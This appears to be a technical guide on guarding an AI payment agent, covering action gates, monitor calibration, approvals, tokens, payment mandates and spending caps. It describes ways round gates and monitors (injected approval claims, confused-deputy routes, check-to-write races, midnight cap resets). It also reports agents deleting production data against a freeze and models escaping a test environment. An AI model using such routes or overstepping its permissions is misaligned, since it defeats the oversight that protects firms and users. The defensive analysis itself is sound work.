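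FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action reaches the monitor and the facts are accurate. An omission can easily make the facts inaccurate, because Datalog treats any unrecorded fact as false. An invoice missing its `UntrustedInput` label therefore counts as clean. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) instead treats unlabelled data as untrusted. This default is better for payments because a forgotten label then causes a blocked request, which is easier to notice than a leak.

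### Exact checks and fallible judgements

A gate can check exactly whether an account is on the approved list, but to decide whether an email contains personal data, it needs a judge that can make mistakes, usually a language model.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to fill in fixed fields, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted source, and leaves the decision to fixed rules. Before deployment, a solver searches every combination of field values for one that the rules would allow in violation of a stated security requirement. If it finds none, this proves that the rules meet the requirement, but not that the model fills in the fields correctly. If the model marks a fraudster's account number as coming from the user, the verified rules will allow the payment to the fraudster.

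On the AgentDojo benchmark, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent model, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 6.1% to zero, while completion of unattacked tasks fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, where agents often have to take legitimate instructions from outside content, the attack success rate fell from 8.6% to 0.7% and completion from 76.7% to 60.0%. Zhang and colleagues had developed the rules for each benchmark on other attack cases from that benchmark. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks, so the attack success rate is of little use without the completion rate.

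*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested how much each kind of check contributes. Its gate uses code to check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and a model to answer questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. In one run of 50 airline tasks, a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded on 50% without the gate, 57% with the model checks alone, 68% with the code checks alone and 72% with both. The difference between code alone and both is only two tasks, but the code checks clearly accounted for most of the improvement. Sending every write back once, whether or not anything was wrong, left success at 50%.

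In the same study's development data, 42 of 101 incorrect calls violated none of the conditions that the gate's questions checked, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the customer's request. Better judges would not catch these errors. A €500 payment can likewise comply with every company rule and still be for the wrong invoice.

### When a gate raises task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports benchmark results from an airline's booking system whose tools accept any well-formed command, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures examined, the final data was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four gates that read the booking records and checked a proposed change before it ran. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a larger repeat. With the stronger GPT-5.2,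 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that run.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its blocks were correct. A gate for baggage rules was correct in only 2 of 42 blocks. Both gates always gave the same answer for the same input, but the baggage gate encoded its rule badly. A firm therefore has to audit fixed rules too, by checking whether a sample of blocked requests should have been blocked.

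The gates didn't help on a retail benchmark, because the shop's own tools already rejected forbidden changes. The invoice firm should therefore focus on rules that the payment provider doesn't enforce. The provider will reject a malformed account number, but it can't detect that the firm paid the same invoice last week by another route.

### Missed violations and false blocks

A judge typically gives each request a score, and the gate blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false blocks. Ray proves that the information available about a request sets a minimum false-block rate for each miss rate, which no combination of judges with the same information can beat. New information can lower this minimum, so telling the judge where an account number came from may help more than adding a second judge.

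The invoice agent makes about 80 requests a day, counting payments and emails, or 10,000 in 125 working days. Suppose that 0.5% of them are violations, and that the judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests.

- There are 50 violations, of which the gate misses 50 × 0.05 = 2.5.
- There are 9,950 legitimate requests, of which the gate blocks 9,950 × 0.02 = 199.

The gate blocks 246.5 requests, but only 47.5 of them are violations, so about four out of five blocks are mistakes. This happens even though the judge is right about 98% of the time, because legitimate requests outnumber violations by 199 to 1.

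Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. If a missed violation costs €500 and a false block takes an employee five minutes, or about €3.30, the misses cost €1,250 and the false blocks about €660. A higher threshold that misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests would cut the cost of false blocks to about €170 but raise the cost of misses to €5,000. The lower threshold is therefore much cheaper for payments, but the higher one would be cheaper for emails where a violation costs only €10.

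Anthropic faced the same trade-off in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that is meant to catch dangerous actions without asking the user to approve each step. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In Anthropic's March figures, relayed by gu-log (2026), the first stage of checking wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full process only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. That trade-off is reasonable for a programmer who would otherwise face hundreds of needless interruptions, but a firm sending money should probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous actions.

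### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from labelled examples and gives a guarantee about misses. The firm collects *n* past violations, has the judge score them, and counts how many the gate would miss at each threshold. If *k* is the number missed, the firm chooses the highest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the gate misses the next violation is then at most α. With 50 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold may miss only one of them. With fewer than 19 examples, the only way to meet the target is to block every request, because even a threshold that misses none of 18 examples has a bound of 1/(18 + 1), or 5.3%. If 0.5% of requests are violations, the firm would have to review about 3,800 requests by hand to find 19 violations.

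Ray's experiments show the effect of a small sample. He tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, and used half of the data for calibration. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of legitimate instructions, which the guarantee allows because it limits only misses.

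The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the next violation and the calibration examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Even then, it holds only on average over calibration samples, so a firm with an unlucky sample may have a higher miss rate. A 5% miss rate per request can also add up to more than 5% over a task with several requests. If a task may involve 20 requests, a simple way to keep the risk for the whole task below 5% is to set a target of 0.25% for each request, which requires at least 399 example violations. The firm can avoid dividing the target by calibrating on whole tasks, but it then needs whole tasks as examples.

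Attackers deliberately break exchangeability. Ray added a short sentence about an administrator's prior approval to the judges' input, and miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The gate can also break exchangeability, because an agent will try something else when its request is blocked. In a paired test of 389 attacked tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. The gate was clearly worth having, but calibration on the original requests could not have predicted those 5 attacks.

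### Routes around the gate

*Complete mediation* is the principle that every access to a protected resource must pass the check for that resource. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that avoids the check. This is hard to establish even for one's own software. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gate into an operating system for agents, first reported that all 123 routes from the agent to the system passed through the gate. It withdrew that figure after a recount found 59 routes, only 43 of which passed through the gate.

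Capable agents may also find routes that their developers didn't know about. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

An agent can sometimes bypass the gate's rules by using a service that the gate allows. Suppose the firm permits requests to its accounting service, which automatically pays any bill marked as approved. The agent can then cause a payment by marking a bill, and the gate won't apply its payment rules because the request looks like bookkeeping. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists this kind of problem among the threats to agents as the "confused deputy", in which a legitimate capability serves an unintended person or purpose. A list of approved destinations can't prevent it. The firm has to find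 out what actions each approved service can trigger, and either disable the automatic payment or apply the payment rules to requests that mark bills as approved.

Mislabeled tools can also escape checking. The gate in *Think Before You Act* checks a call only if someone has classed it as a write or as a hand-off to a human, so it would miss a tool named `get_quote` that also reserves stock if that tool were classed as a read. Even a plain web request can leak the firm's bank balance to an outsider in its URL. *Kairos* therefore treats fetching content as an external effect, and its monitor must decide on the request before it is sent because the agent needs the real response to continue. A cautious firm would class every tool as a write until someone has shown otherwise.

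Some gates are also designed to let calls through without passing a check. *Think Before You Act* allows two revisions of a rejected write and then executes the next proposal unchecked, so that the gate can't block an agent forever. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* allow the call if their own code crashes. Both choices make sense for benchmarks that measure completed tasks. In a payment system, however, the first design would eventually let a duplicate payment through if the agent kept proposing it. A payment gate should therefore block the call when its code crashes or the revisions run out.

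### Changes between the check and the effect

A request can pass the gate's check and become unacceptable before it takes effect. For example, the gate might confirm at 10:00:00 that supplier K is not on hold, purchasing might place a hold at 10:00:01, and the payment might go out at 10:00:02.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. When they forced a change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of trials had an unsafe effect, the same rate as with no check. With random timing, the rate was at most 0.2%. The gap therefore rarely causes accidents, but it is a serious weakness if someone can time a change deliberately.

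Guards that checked again as part of the write itself prevented every unsafe effect the researchers had written conditions for, but they differed in how often they blocked harmless changes. One guard compared version numbers and refused to write if the record had changed at all since the agent read it, which blocked 80% of the harmless changes. Another checked only the conditions that mattered for the operation and blocked no harmless changes. For the invoice firm, the first guard would stop a payment because a clerk had corrected supplier K's phone number, while the second would check only the hold and the account number.

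When the guard checked the version using the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had read. When the surrounding software kept its own record of the version, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

The more selective guard let through all five hazards that the researchers had left off its list of conditions, including a role granted after its approval had expired. When the authorisation was in a separate system, 9.1% of forced trials still ended in an unsafe write, because someone could withdraw the permission after the check.

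Agents retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when the gate returned only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when it returned the condition that had failed and its current value. A gate should therefore return a specific reason, such as "supplier K is on hold since 10:00:01", instead of "request rejected", and still check every retry.

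The invoice firm can apply the stronger method only to its own records. It can lock supplier K's entry while it checks for a hold and sends the payment request, so that purchasing can't place a hold until the request has been sent. But the payment takes effect in the provider's system, which the lock doesn't cover. If the provider waits an hour to process the payment and purchasing places a hold during that time, the firm can only ask the provider to cancel.

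## How permission for a specific action is granted

The API key that the gate adds to a payment request shows the payment provider that the sender holds the firm's key, but not that anyone at the firm wanted supplier K to receive €500. An API key or token is a *credential*, and someone usually set its limits long before the request, whereas an *approval* is a decision about one action.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the difference with an incident from July 2025. An agent on the software-building platform Replit was working for the company SaaStr, which had repeatedly told it to freeze changes. The agent still ran a database command that deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The command went through because the same credential worked for both the development and production databases. As with the PocketOS token, the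 agent could do whatever the credential allowed, regardless of what its user wanted.

### From API keys to tokens for one payment

An API key is the broadest kind of credential. Some providers let customers limit a key to certain functions, but the key normally works for any number of requests until someone replaces it.

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in at an *authorisation server* and approves the access, and the server issues the program an *access token*. The service that holds the data or money checks this token on every request. The usual limits are *scopes*, labels such as `files:read`. A scope called `payments:write` would let the invoice agent make payments without restricting the payee or amount.

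Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension defined in RFC 9396, can specify both the amount and the recipient of a payment. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) gives the example of a request to pay €123.50 to "Merchant A" at a stated account. The authorisation server shows these details to the user, and after the user consents, the server and the payment API enforce them together.

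An entry that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations, so a program that should only read contacts and write photos needs two entries. The standard has no general method for deciding whether a new request asks for more than the user has already approved, because each API defines its own fields. A program also cannot look up which fields an API accepts, according to Zehavi (2026), whose draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* proposes a way to do so. Without such a method, the invoice firm would have to work out the fields with its provider.

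Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. A *sender-bound* token works only together with a private key, so a copy of the token alone is useless. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an individual's draft for agent authorisation, calls this requirement proof of possession. In one method, the program signs each request with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key linked to the token. An attacker who controls the program can still make it sign requests.

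A *macaroon* is a token to which its holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The provider starts with a secret key *k* and computes a signature with HMAC, a function that mixes a secret with a text. Each new restriction uses the previous signature as its secret:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "payee = supplier K")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount ≤ €500")

The agent passes on the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not the earlier signatures. The recipient can add a third restriction but can't remove the second, because that would require working backwards from *s*₂ to *s*₁. The provider recomputes the chain from *k* and checks that the request satisfies every restriction. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, objects that only someone with the shared secret can verify a macaroon and that its restrictions can't express complex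 policies. Needing the secret matters little when the provider both issues and checks the token, but it prevents a bank or merchant without *k* from checking it.

| Credential | Who issues it | What it restricts | Who checks it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The provider | The account, sometimes certain functions | The provider | Anything the key allows, until someone revokes it |
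| OAuth token with scopes | The authorisation server | Kinds of action | The service | Pay anyone any amount, if the scope covers payments |
| Token with rich details | The authorisation server | Payee, amount and other fields | The service, with the authorisation server | Make the named payment, perhaps repeatedly |
| Single-use token for one payment | The authorisation server or provider | One exact payment | The provider, which must also record its use | Make that payment early |
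| Sender-bound token | The authorisation server | Who can use it, besides its other limits | The service | Nothing without the private key |
| Macaroon | The provider; holders add limits | Whatever the added restrictions state | The provider | Anything the restrictions still allow |

Even a single-use token for exactly €500 doesn't prove that anyone wanted the payment. If the agent reads a forged invoice and requests permission to pay it, and the authorisation server grants the request automatically, the fraudster receives €500 through a correctly authorised payment.

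### One approval, from digest to payment

The firm can make sure that someone wants a particular payment by having a person approve its exact content. The procedure below adapts the one in UT Austin's slides to invoice 117.

1. The gate writes the payment in its standard form, with an expiry time:

```
{"account":"DE02100100109307118603",
 "amount_cents":50000,
 "currency":"EUR",
 "expires":"2026-12-07T10:15:00Z",
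 "invoice":"INV117",
 "supplier":"K"}
```

2. The gate computes a *digest* of this text with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives it too. Call this digest *D*.
3. A screen that the agent can't alter shows the payment to a clerk, who approves it at 10:00. The gate stores *D*, the clerk's identity and a *nonce*, which is a random number identifying this approval. The agent has no access to this record.
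4. At 10:04 the gate is ready to send. It recomputes the digest from the request it is about to send and the expiry time, and compares the result with *D*. It also checks the clock and confirms again that supplier K isn't on hold, that the account is still on the supplier list and that nobody has paid the invoice.
5. The gate marks the nonce as used and then sends the request. If it sent the request first, a second copy of the gate might find the nonce unused and pay again.

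| What happens after the clerk approves | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| The amount changes to €5,000 | Blocks the payment because the digest no longer matches |
| One digit of the account number changes | Blocks it for the same reason |
| The agent writes "INV-0117" instead of "INV 117" | Sends it, since both have the same standard form |
| Purchasing puts supplier K on hold at 10:03 | Blocks it, although the digest still matches |
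| The agent proposes the payment again at 10:06 | Blocks it because the nonce has been used |
| The gate isn't ready until 10:16 | Blocks it because the approval has expired |

After the gate blocks a payment, it can prepare a new one for the clerk to consider. UT Austin's slides warn against applying an old approval to changed circumstances and against treating an approver's unavailability as consent. For irreversible actions such as deleting data, they recommend approval by two people or an emergency procedure with stronger checks.

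Suppose the clerk had instead approved the instruction "pay the invoices" at 9:00. The agent would choose the payees, the amounts and the number of payments during the day. The approval would cover a forged invoice that arrived at 11:00 as well as the real ones, and the gate would have no digest to compare it with.

The firm could get most of the convenience by showing the clerk all 40 payments on one screen. One digest for the whole list would block a forty-first payment, but correcting one invoice would invalidate the approval for the other 39. A separate digest for each payment avoids this. Either way, if the clerk overlooks a forged invoice, every digest will match and the gate will allow the fraudulent payment.

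### Approval fatigue

Clerks who approve 40 payments a day may stop reading them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so how often people stop a dangerous one matters more. According to the vendor blog Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's comparison caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting its own feature, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own systems, but the steep decline still suggests that people review prompts less carefully as they see more of them.

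Hyrax also cites a finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans but approve individual prompts without reading them. That may be right, but users may also reject plans more often because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous.

Reviewers of code written by agents show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that their approval rate rose over time and that they wrote 28% fewer comments. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Earned trust in the agents could explain some of this, but the paper argues that habit is more likely, since reviewers with well-founded trust would still be expected to inspect the code as closely as before.

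Poor prompts make the problem worse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever code is in that file to run. Inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups.

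Many people grant permanent permission to avoid further prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. When an experimental interface offered permissions limited to a certain scope, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the comparison interface. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people grant some overly broad permissions because of the options they are given. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

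The invoice firm could let the gate's fixed rules handle payments under €2,000 to known accounts and send the clerk only larger payments and payments to new accounts. If that leaves three payments a day instead of 40, the clerk has time to compare each with its invoice. The firm can also test whether the clerk is checking carefully. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong but harmless proposals and blocking them before they take effect. For example, the gate might show the clerk a payment with a wrong account number once a week and discard it whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk approves most of these test payments, the firm should treat the agent as operating without human approval.

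### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the clerk authorises the invoice agent to pay up to €25,000 today, and the agent has a sub-agent handle supplier K. If the agent hands over its own bearer token, the sub-agent can spend the whole €25,000 on any supplier. With OAuth, the agent can instead exchange its token for a narrower one at the authorisation server. But as *AIP* points out, ordinary OAuth tokens carry no record of the chain of delegation. The service can verify the sub-agent's token, but not that the authority came from the clerk through the agent.

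*APS* (2026), another individual's draft submitted to the IETF, proposes chains of signed grants in which no grant can exceed the scope, spending limit or duration of the one before. For example, the clerk signs a grant that lets the agent spend up to €25,000 with approved suppliers until 18:00, and the agent signs one that lets the sub-agent spend up to €500 with supplier K until 11:00. Whoever checks the chain verifies both signatures and compares each limit in the second grant with the one in the first. A €30,000 grant to the sub-agent would fail this check because it exceeds the agent's own limit.

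However, comparing each link with its parent doesn't limit total spending. The agent could authorize 60 sub-agents to spend €500 each, and every chain would be valid even though together they allow €30,000. Preventing this requires a shared count of spending, like the daily total the invoice firm's gate keeps.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets merchants and payment companies check what a user approved. The user's permission is a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a *checkout mandate* for the goods, which the merchant checks, and a *payment mandate* for the money, which the payment side checks. For a specific purchase, both contain a digest of the merchant-signed checkout, so a thief can't use them for another purchase.

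If the user is present, they approve the final checkout directly. If not, they sign an *open* mandate in advance, which sets limits and specifies the agent's public key. The agent later signs a *closed* mandate for a specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the party checking the closed mandate to compare it with every limit in the open one and reject any limit it doesn't recognise. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandate allows up to $200 at a single merchant and is valid for an hour, and the agent signs a closed mandate for a $199 pair of trainers.

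AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user approves a mandate must therefore run on ordinary code, without a language model.

The protocol is weaker against repeated use. An agent could sign closed mandates for two $199 purchases, each within the $200 limit. AP2 forbids the agent from signing the second until it receives a signed rejection of the first, but relies on ordinary code alongside the model to follow this rule. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. Unless a payment company also tracks the mandates, the user is relying on the agent's software to keep total losses within $200.

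AP2 suits shopping better than the invoice firm's payments. Supplier K would have to sign its invoice the way a merchant signs a checkout, and the firm's provider would have to check mandates. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another. A mandate can later serve as evidence in a dispute, but Stone (2026) notes in *VCAP-AP2* that AP2 does not handle escrow or settlement, and proposes linking it to a protocol that does.

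Adoption is at an early stage. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard a related framework, Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group for payments. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop. As of 28 July 2026, Lumar, a vendor that tracks such protocols, had found early pilots but no verified production use by third parties.

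PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes proposed services from EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, that would let payment companies register and look up what a consumer authorised. PYMNTS also found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

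Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, makes authorisation optional. Its rules apply to servers reached over HTTP. Programs that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment.

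Servers that follow the rules use OAuth 2.1 and bearer tokens. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious invoice-reading server therefore can't use the token it receives to make payments at the firm's payment server. Servers also mustn't pass these tokens on, so the payment server needs a separate credential for the payment provider. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that tying tokens to a server has been mandatory since mid-2025. The July revision added other protections, such as a check on which authorisation server sent a reply.

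If a token lacks a scope that a request needs, the server should return the required scopes, which can depend on the request's details. For example, the firm's payment server could require an extra scope for payments above €2,000. The agent's software is then supposed to ask for a new token with both the old and new scopes, so that it keeps its earlier permissions. So after one approved payment of €3,000, the agent could make other payments above €2,000 with the same token without asking again.

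Permissions can grow in other ways too. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features and keep them after those features are removed. An attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools gets the permissions of all of them. A June 2026 extension lets a company's identity provider grant access to every approved server at login, according to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). This spares employees a series of prompts, but an employee who logs in hasn't approved a specific action, such as paying an invoice.

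Servers may also implement the rules badly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier work which found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. On such a server, one agent could make a payment with permission that a user gave to a different agent. Even a server that follows every core rule checks only that the token is valid for that server and has the right scopes. The firm therefore still needs its own gate to compare each payment with the clerk's approval.

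### When withdrawing permission comes too late

Suppose the gate sends the payment for invoice 117 at 10:04, and the provider accepts it immediately but carries it out at 11:04. At 10:30 the clerk discovers that the invoice is forged and revokes the token. The provider will still pay at 11:04 unless it checks the token's authority again before paying.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of provider. With the first, withdrawing permission later doesn't invalidate a request the provider has already accepted. With the second, the provider itself has to check permission again later or offer a way to terminate the request.

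Expiry times have the same problem. The clerk's approval expires at 10:15, so the gate can't send the payment at 10:16. But if the gate sends it before 10:15, the provider can still carry it out at 11:04. If the API accepts a latest execution time, the gate should set it to 10:15.

A revoked token may also keep working for a while, because some services verify a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without checking with the authorisation server that it is still valid. A thief could keep using a one-hour token until it expires. If the thief also has a *refresh token*, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, the firm has to revoke that too. Replacing a broad token with a narrower one isn't enough, because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues note, the user's earlier authorisation stays unchanged.

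After discovering the forgery, the firm should block further payments at the gate, revoke the tokens and separately ask the provider to cancel each payment it has already accepted. The firm can test beforehand whether revoking a token stops a scheduled payment by scheduling a €1 payment to its own account, revoking the token before the payment is due and seeing whether the money arrives. It should repeat the test for each type of payment it uses, since the provider may check instant and scheduled transfers at different times.

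## How the possible damage is limited in advance

Revoking a token may not stop a payment that the provider has already accepted, and a clerk may unknowingly approve a forged invoice. The firm can still limit its possible losses in advance by capping daily payments. A cap of €25,000 a day applies to every payment, fraudulent or genuine, so it works even when no check detects the fraud.

### Limits at the gate and limits at the provider

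| Limit | Who enforces it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | The gate or the provider | Send many payments just below it |
| Maximum per day or month | The gate or the provider | Take the full amount again in the next period |
| Payments per minute or hour | Mostly the gate, since providers tend to set rate limits to protect their own servers | Send a few large payments, or steal slowly |
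| List of permitted recipients | The gate, or a provider that accepts payments only to a named payee | Use a recipient on the list |
| Separate account with a small balance | The provider | Take the whole balance and any automatic top-ups |
| Single-use payment credential | The provider | Make one payment, up to its maximum |

An attacker who takes over the machine running the gate can switch off the gate's limits, or copy the API key and send requests directly to the provider. The provider checks its limits on its own machines against its own count of payments, so it refuses payments over the limit no matter who sends the request. This protection works only if the stolen key can't be used to raise the limit.

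Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* explains how businesses can cap spending on the cards they issue, per purchase, day, week or month. Customers change these caps through the API, so a thief with the right key could raise a cap before spending. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains that some customers can also let an agent create cards and cardholders. Such an agent could get around a card's limit by creating another card. The firm should keep the key that manages cards and limits away from both the agent and the gate.

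According to the European Parliament's summary of the EU's rules on instant bank transfers, providers should let customers who ask for it set a maximum amount per day or per transfer. Customers can change this maximum at any time before they place an order, so the agent's login must not allow the agent to change it.

Some providers also restrict the recipient. Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent* gives an example of a British recurring-payment permission that names one payee and allows up to £250 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which covers purchases through ChatGPT, the merchant's payment company issues a single-use token for one merchant and one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time.

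Provider-side limits have gaps too. Stripe adds up card spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so a quick burst of purchases may exceed a daily cap before the total updates. Stripe can also ask the customer's server to approve each purchase, but if the server doesn't answer within the default timeout of two seconds, the card's preset rules apply. Those rules therefore have to be strict enough to limit spending when the server is down.

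Even a single-use card can be charged twice. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, Stripe cancels such a card after its first payment, but card network rules require Stripe to process a *force post*, a charge that a merchant submits without prior authorisation. In Stripe's example, a card is charged $15, cancelled, and then charged another $5, and the customer may have to dispute the second charge.

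Keeping only a small balance in the account that funds the card is a simpler way to limit spending. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks that this account has enough money before it approves a card purchase. But if the firm's bank automatically refills it from the main account whenever it falls below €5,000, the attacker can eventually spend everything in the main account. A person should therefore make each top-up, after checking what the last one paid for.

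### How much an attacker can take before someone stops the payments

Let *D* be the time from the first fraudulent payment until someone detects the fraud, and *S* the time from detection until the firm has stopped the payments. The attack then lasts *D* + *S*. If at most *r* payments go through per minute and none exceeds *m*, the attacker takes at most *r* · *m* · (*D* + *S*) in that time. The provider may also have accepted *q* payments that it hasn't yet carried out. Unless the firm can still cancel them, they add up to *q* · *m*. If a cap *C* limits the total as well, the loss *L* can't exceed the smaller of the two amounts:

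*L* ≤ min(*C*, *r* · *m* · (*D* + *S*) + *q* · *m*)

Suppose the gate allows 10 payments a minute of up to €1,000 each. Detection takes 15 minutes, stopping takes another 5, and 5 payments are in flight at the end.

- Payments during the attack: 10 × €1,000 × 20 = €200,000
- Payments in flight: 5 × €1,000 = €5,000

Without a cap, the firm could lose €205,000. A cap of €25,000 a day reduces this to €25,000.

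The attacker reaches the cap after two and a half minutes, so detecting the fraud in 7 minutes instead of 15 would not reduce the loss. Detecting and stopping the fraud would have to take less than two minutes to keep the loss below the cap.

Slowing the payments down helps more. The firm makes only about 40 payments a day, so the gate could space them six minutes apart and still finish in about four hours. At most four payments would then go out in the 20 minutes, and even with five more in flight, the firm would lose no more than €9,000. A limit of ten payments an hour would protect the firm less, because it has the same average rate but lets all ten go out in the first minute.

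Software can enforce *C*, *r* and *m*, but *D* and *S* are only estimates. *D* has no upper limit if nobody notices the fraud, and the daily cap resets each day. An attack from Friday noon to Monday noon spans four calendar days and could cost €100,000. If the attacker also controls the gate, the gate's values for *r* and *m* no longer hold, and the firm depends on the provider's limits.

### The daily cap at midnight

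Even a short attack can cost twice the daily cap if the provider counts by calendar day. The attacker can take €25,000 just before midnight and another €25,000 just after. At 10 payments a minute, taking the full €50,000 takes five minutes.

Stripe's daily limits restart at midnight UTC, which is 1 a.m. in Germany in winter, when the firm's staff are probably asleep. Stripe's guide for agents describes spending limits as covering a "rolling period", so someone who reads only that page could miss that twice the daily limit can be spent around midnight. Yapily, a company that connects businesses to banks, also restarts its limits at midnight UTC, even if the customer gave permission in the afternoon. Monthly limits allow the same doubling at the turn of the month. Under Modulr's example permission, a payee could collect £1,000 on 31 January and another £1,000 on 1 February.

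The gate can avoid this by adding up the payments of the previous 24 hours before it allows another. If the gate fails, the provider's calendar-day cap still limits the loss to €50,000. Halving the cap from €25,000 to €12,500 would reduce the possible loss to €25,000, but it would also block part of an ordinary day's €20,000 in payments.

### Reserving money before sending a request

Several requests running at once can exceed a budget even if each one passes a budget check. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of AI agents overspending and reproduces one recurring cause. In the reproduction, three workers shared a budget of 60 units for calls to a language model. Each worker checked that the budget could cover its call, waited for the model's answer and then recorded the call's cost, 23 units. All three passed the check before any recorded a cost, so together they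 spent 69 units.

This error occurred in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error works but not how often it occurs in practice. When each worker had to reserve an estimated 31 units before its call, only one call fit within the budget and no trial exceeded it.

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes how a database can let many transactions draw on the same quantity, such as a warehouse's stock, without locking the record and making the others wait until each one finishes. The database sets aside the amount each transaction requests. It tracks the lowest and highest amounts that could remain, depending on which open transactions succeed, and grants a request only if the lowest amount stays within the limit.

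The table applies this to the invoice firm when €1,200 remains of the day's budget and three payments of €500 are waiting.

| Event | Lowest possible remainder | Highest possible remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Start | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| Payment A reserves €500 | €700 | €1,200 |
| Payment B reserves €500 | €200 | €1,200 |
| The gate refuses payment C, which would lower the minimum to −€300 | €200 | €1,200 |
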